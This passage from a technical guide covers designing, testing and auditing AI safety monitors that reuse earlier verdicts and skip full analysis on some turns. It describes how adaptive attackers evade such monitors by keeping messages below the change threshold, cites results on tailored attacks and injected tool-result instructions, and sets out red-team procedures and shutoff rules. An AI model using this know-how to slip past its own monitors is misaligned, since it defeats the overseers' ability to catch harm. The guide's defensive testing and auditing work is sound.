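Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A test that accepts any alarm would count these as successes, but in use they would interrupt people before anything harmful had happened. Judging the agent's actions also worked better than judging the intent of the tasks across both kinds of attack. When tool results contained malicious instructions, the monitor that judged intent had an AUROC of 0.52, little better than guessing, while the monitor that judged actions in light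 of the full history reached 0.985.

An operator can audit skipped turns by checking whether a full analysis ran inside the harm window. For attacks through tool results, half the windows were at most two messages long. A random schedule would often miss a window that short, which is another reason to require a full analysis before any consequential action.

The benchmark has important limits. One model wrote all the agent behaviour and tool results. When two models labelled where harm began in 40 transcripts, they chose the same message only 67.5% of the time. Pramod and colleagues also state that a good score does not measure robustness to an intentional adversary.

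### Testing against attackers who adapt

The transcripts in any fixed set of attacks come from attackers who were facing some other system, so none of their messages were chosen to stay below the tested monitor's change threshold. Developers who test repeatedly on the same set also end up fitting the monitor to it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tailored attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Two defences had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but let through more than 95% of the tailored ones. In a separate competition, over 500 participants together broke every defence they attacked. On a subset of the competition's tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants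 together succeeded every time.

None of the 12 defenses was a monitor that reuses verdicts, and many of the attacks targeted instructions hidden in documents or tool results, so the success rates don't predict how often this kind of monitor would fail. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against less sophisticated attackers. But testing a monitor only on recorded attacks provides no evidence that it can resist an adaptive attacker.

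An operator should organise adaptive testing as an authorised security exercise:

1. **Set the scope in writing.** Name the testers, the systems they may attack, the dates and the person who can stop the test. Use a separate copy of the service with no customer data, and disconnect tools that could affect the outside world.
2. **Choose a harmless target.** For most of the work, the operator can add a rule that forbids an innocent subject, such as varnish, and ask testers to get past it. This exercises the change test and stored state without producing dangerous text. A small, vetted team can then test the real policy.
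3. **Increase the testers' knowledge in stages.** Start with people who see only the assistant's replies, then explain the design, and finally show them the distances and skip decisions. The difference between stages shows how much the monitor depends on secrecy.
4. **Define success in advance.** The most informative result is a conversation that the monitor flags with reuse off but misses with reuse on. Record how many attempts each success took, and have a person confirm it, because automated judges can make mistakes.
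5. **Limit disclosure.** Store successful transcripts under restricted access with a deletion date. Tell the developers first, and publish the kind of failure and its frequency rather than working examples.

The testers should attack again after each repair, because a fix for one transcript may not stop the same attack in different words. If they fail, they have shown only that they couldn't beat the monitor with the effort they put in, not that it is secure.

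### Checking skipped turns in production

Before turning reuse on for real users, the operator can run it in shadow mode. The monitor still analyzes every turn in full and acts on the result, but it also records whether the change test would have skipped the turn. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong et al., 2026) uses this kind of paired comparison to decide when an AI system may reuse a stored answer, and restarts the process whenever the underlying facts change. The operator of a monitor should likewise restart the process after introducing a new classifier or policy.

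Once reuse is on, the monitor should still run full analyses on a random sample of the turns that the change test would skip. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, show how to estimate the number of errors from such a sample. If the monitor checks each of these turns with probability *φ* and finds *A* wrong skip decisions, the estimated number of wrong decisions among the turns it really skipped is

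*A* × (1 − *φ*)/*φ*

A monitor that already has a 20% chance of running a full analysis at every turn can make this estimate with little extra computation, by also running the change test on the turns it analyses and recording the result. Suppose the change test would skip 100,000 turns, the monitor analyses 20,000 of them at random, and 30 of those need an alarm. The estimate is then 30 × 0.8/0.2 = 120 wrong skips among the other 80,000. If *φ* varies between turns, the operator applies the formula to each error separately.

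Cui and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average for requests in any order, if each random draw is independent of what came before. The proof should therefore hold even when an attacker chooses the messages, as long as the attacker can't predict the draws. The estimate counts turns rather than attacks, and one attack can account for several turns. It also misses errors that the full analysis can't detect, so people should review a small sample.

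In one test, the subject matter of the requests shifted over time, and a threshold chosen on the first 10% of requests produced more than 11 times the permitted error rate. The proposed system compares its estimated errors with the permitted number as it runs, and reuses cached results less often when the estimate exceeds that number. It stayed within the limit in all 15 test conditions.

A monitor needs a stricter error limit than an ordinary cache. If one turn in 1,000 is harmful, a rule that allows errors on 0.5% of all turns would let the monitor miss every harmful turn. Real attacks may also be too rare for random checks to find many. The operator should therefore regularly send known attack transcripts through the live monitor from marked test accounts, and set a separate limit on how many the monitor may miss.

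Unusual skip rates can reveal problems sooner. A sudden rise across the whole service may mean that an update broke the change test, while a rise for one account may mean that someone has learned to stay below the threshold. A fall may mean that a user is deliberately forcing compute-heavy analyses. The operator should track the rate by account, language and software version, and set alert levels based on its normal variation. It should also investigate when many distances fall just below the threshold.

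### When to switch reuse off

The rule for disabling skips shouldn't let a long record of correct skips cancel out new errors. Zhou and colleagues found that systems that count successes and failures equally can be very slow to detect that a stored answer is no longer correct. They recommend a cumulative sum (CUSUM) weighted by likelihood ratios. If wrong decisions normally make up 0.1% of the sampled skips and the operator wants to detect a rise to 0.5%, each error adds ln(0.005/0.001) = 1.61 to the total. Each correct skip subtracts only 0.004, so it takes about 400 correct skips to offset one error.

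| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| The weighted total passes its threshold | Switch reuse off for the whole service |
| The classifier, policy, vector model or change test changes | Switch reuse off until the new version passes in shadow mode |
| Random checks stop running, or their logs are incomplete | Switch reuse off until they work again |
| An attack gets through on a skipped turn | Switch reuse off for similar conversations and trace the cause |
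| The skip rate for an account is far outside its normal range | Run a full analysis on every turn for that account until someone has reviewed it |

Switching reuse off requires spare computing capacity. If the monitor normally follows the combined schedule, its workload for 50-turn chats could rise about 2.7-fold within minutes. The operator should rehearse the switch under a realistic load and decide in advance which replies to delay if capacity runs short. Before turning reuse back on, they should repeat the paired test with the new failures added to the transcripts.
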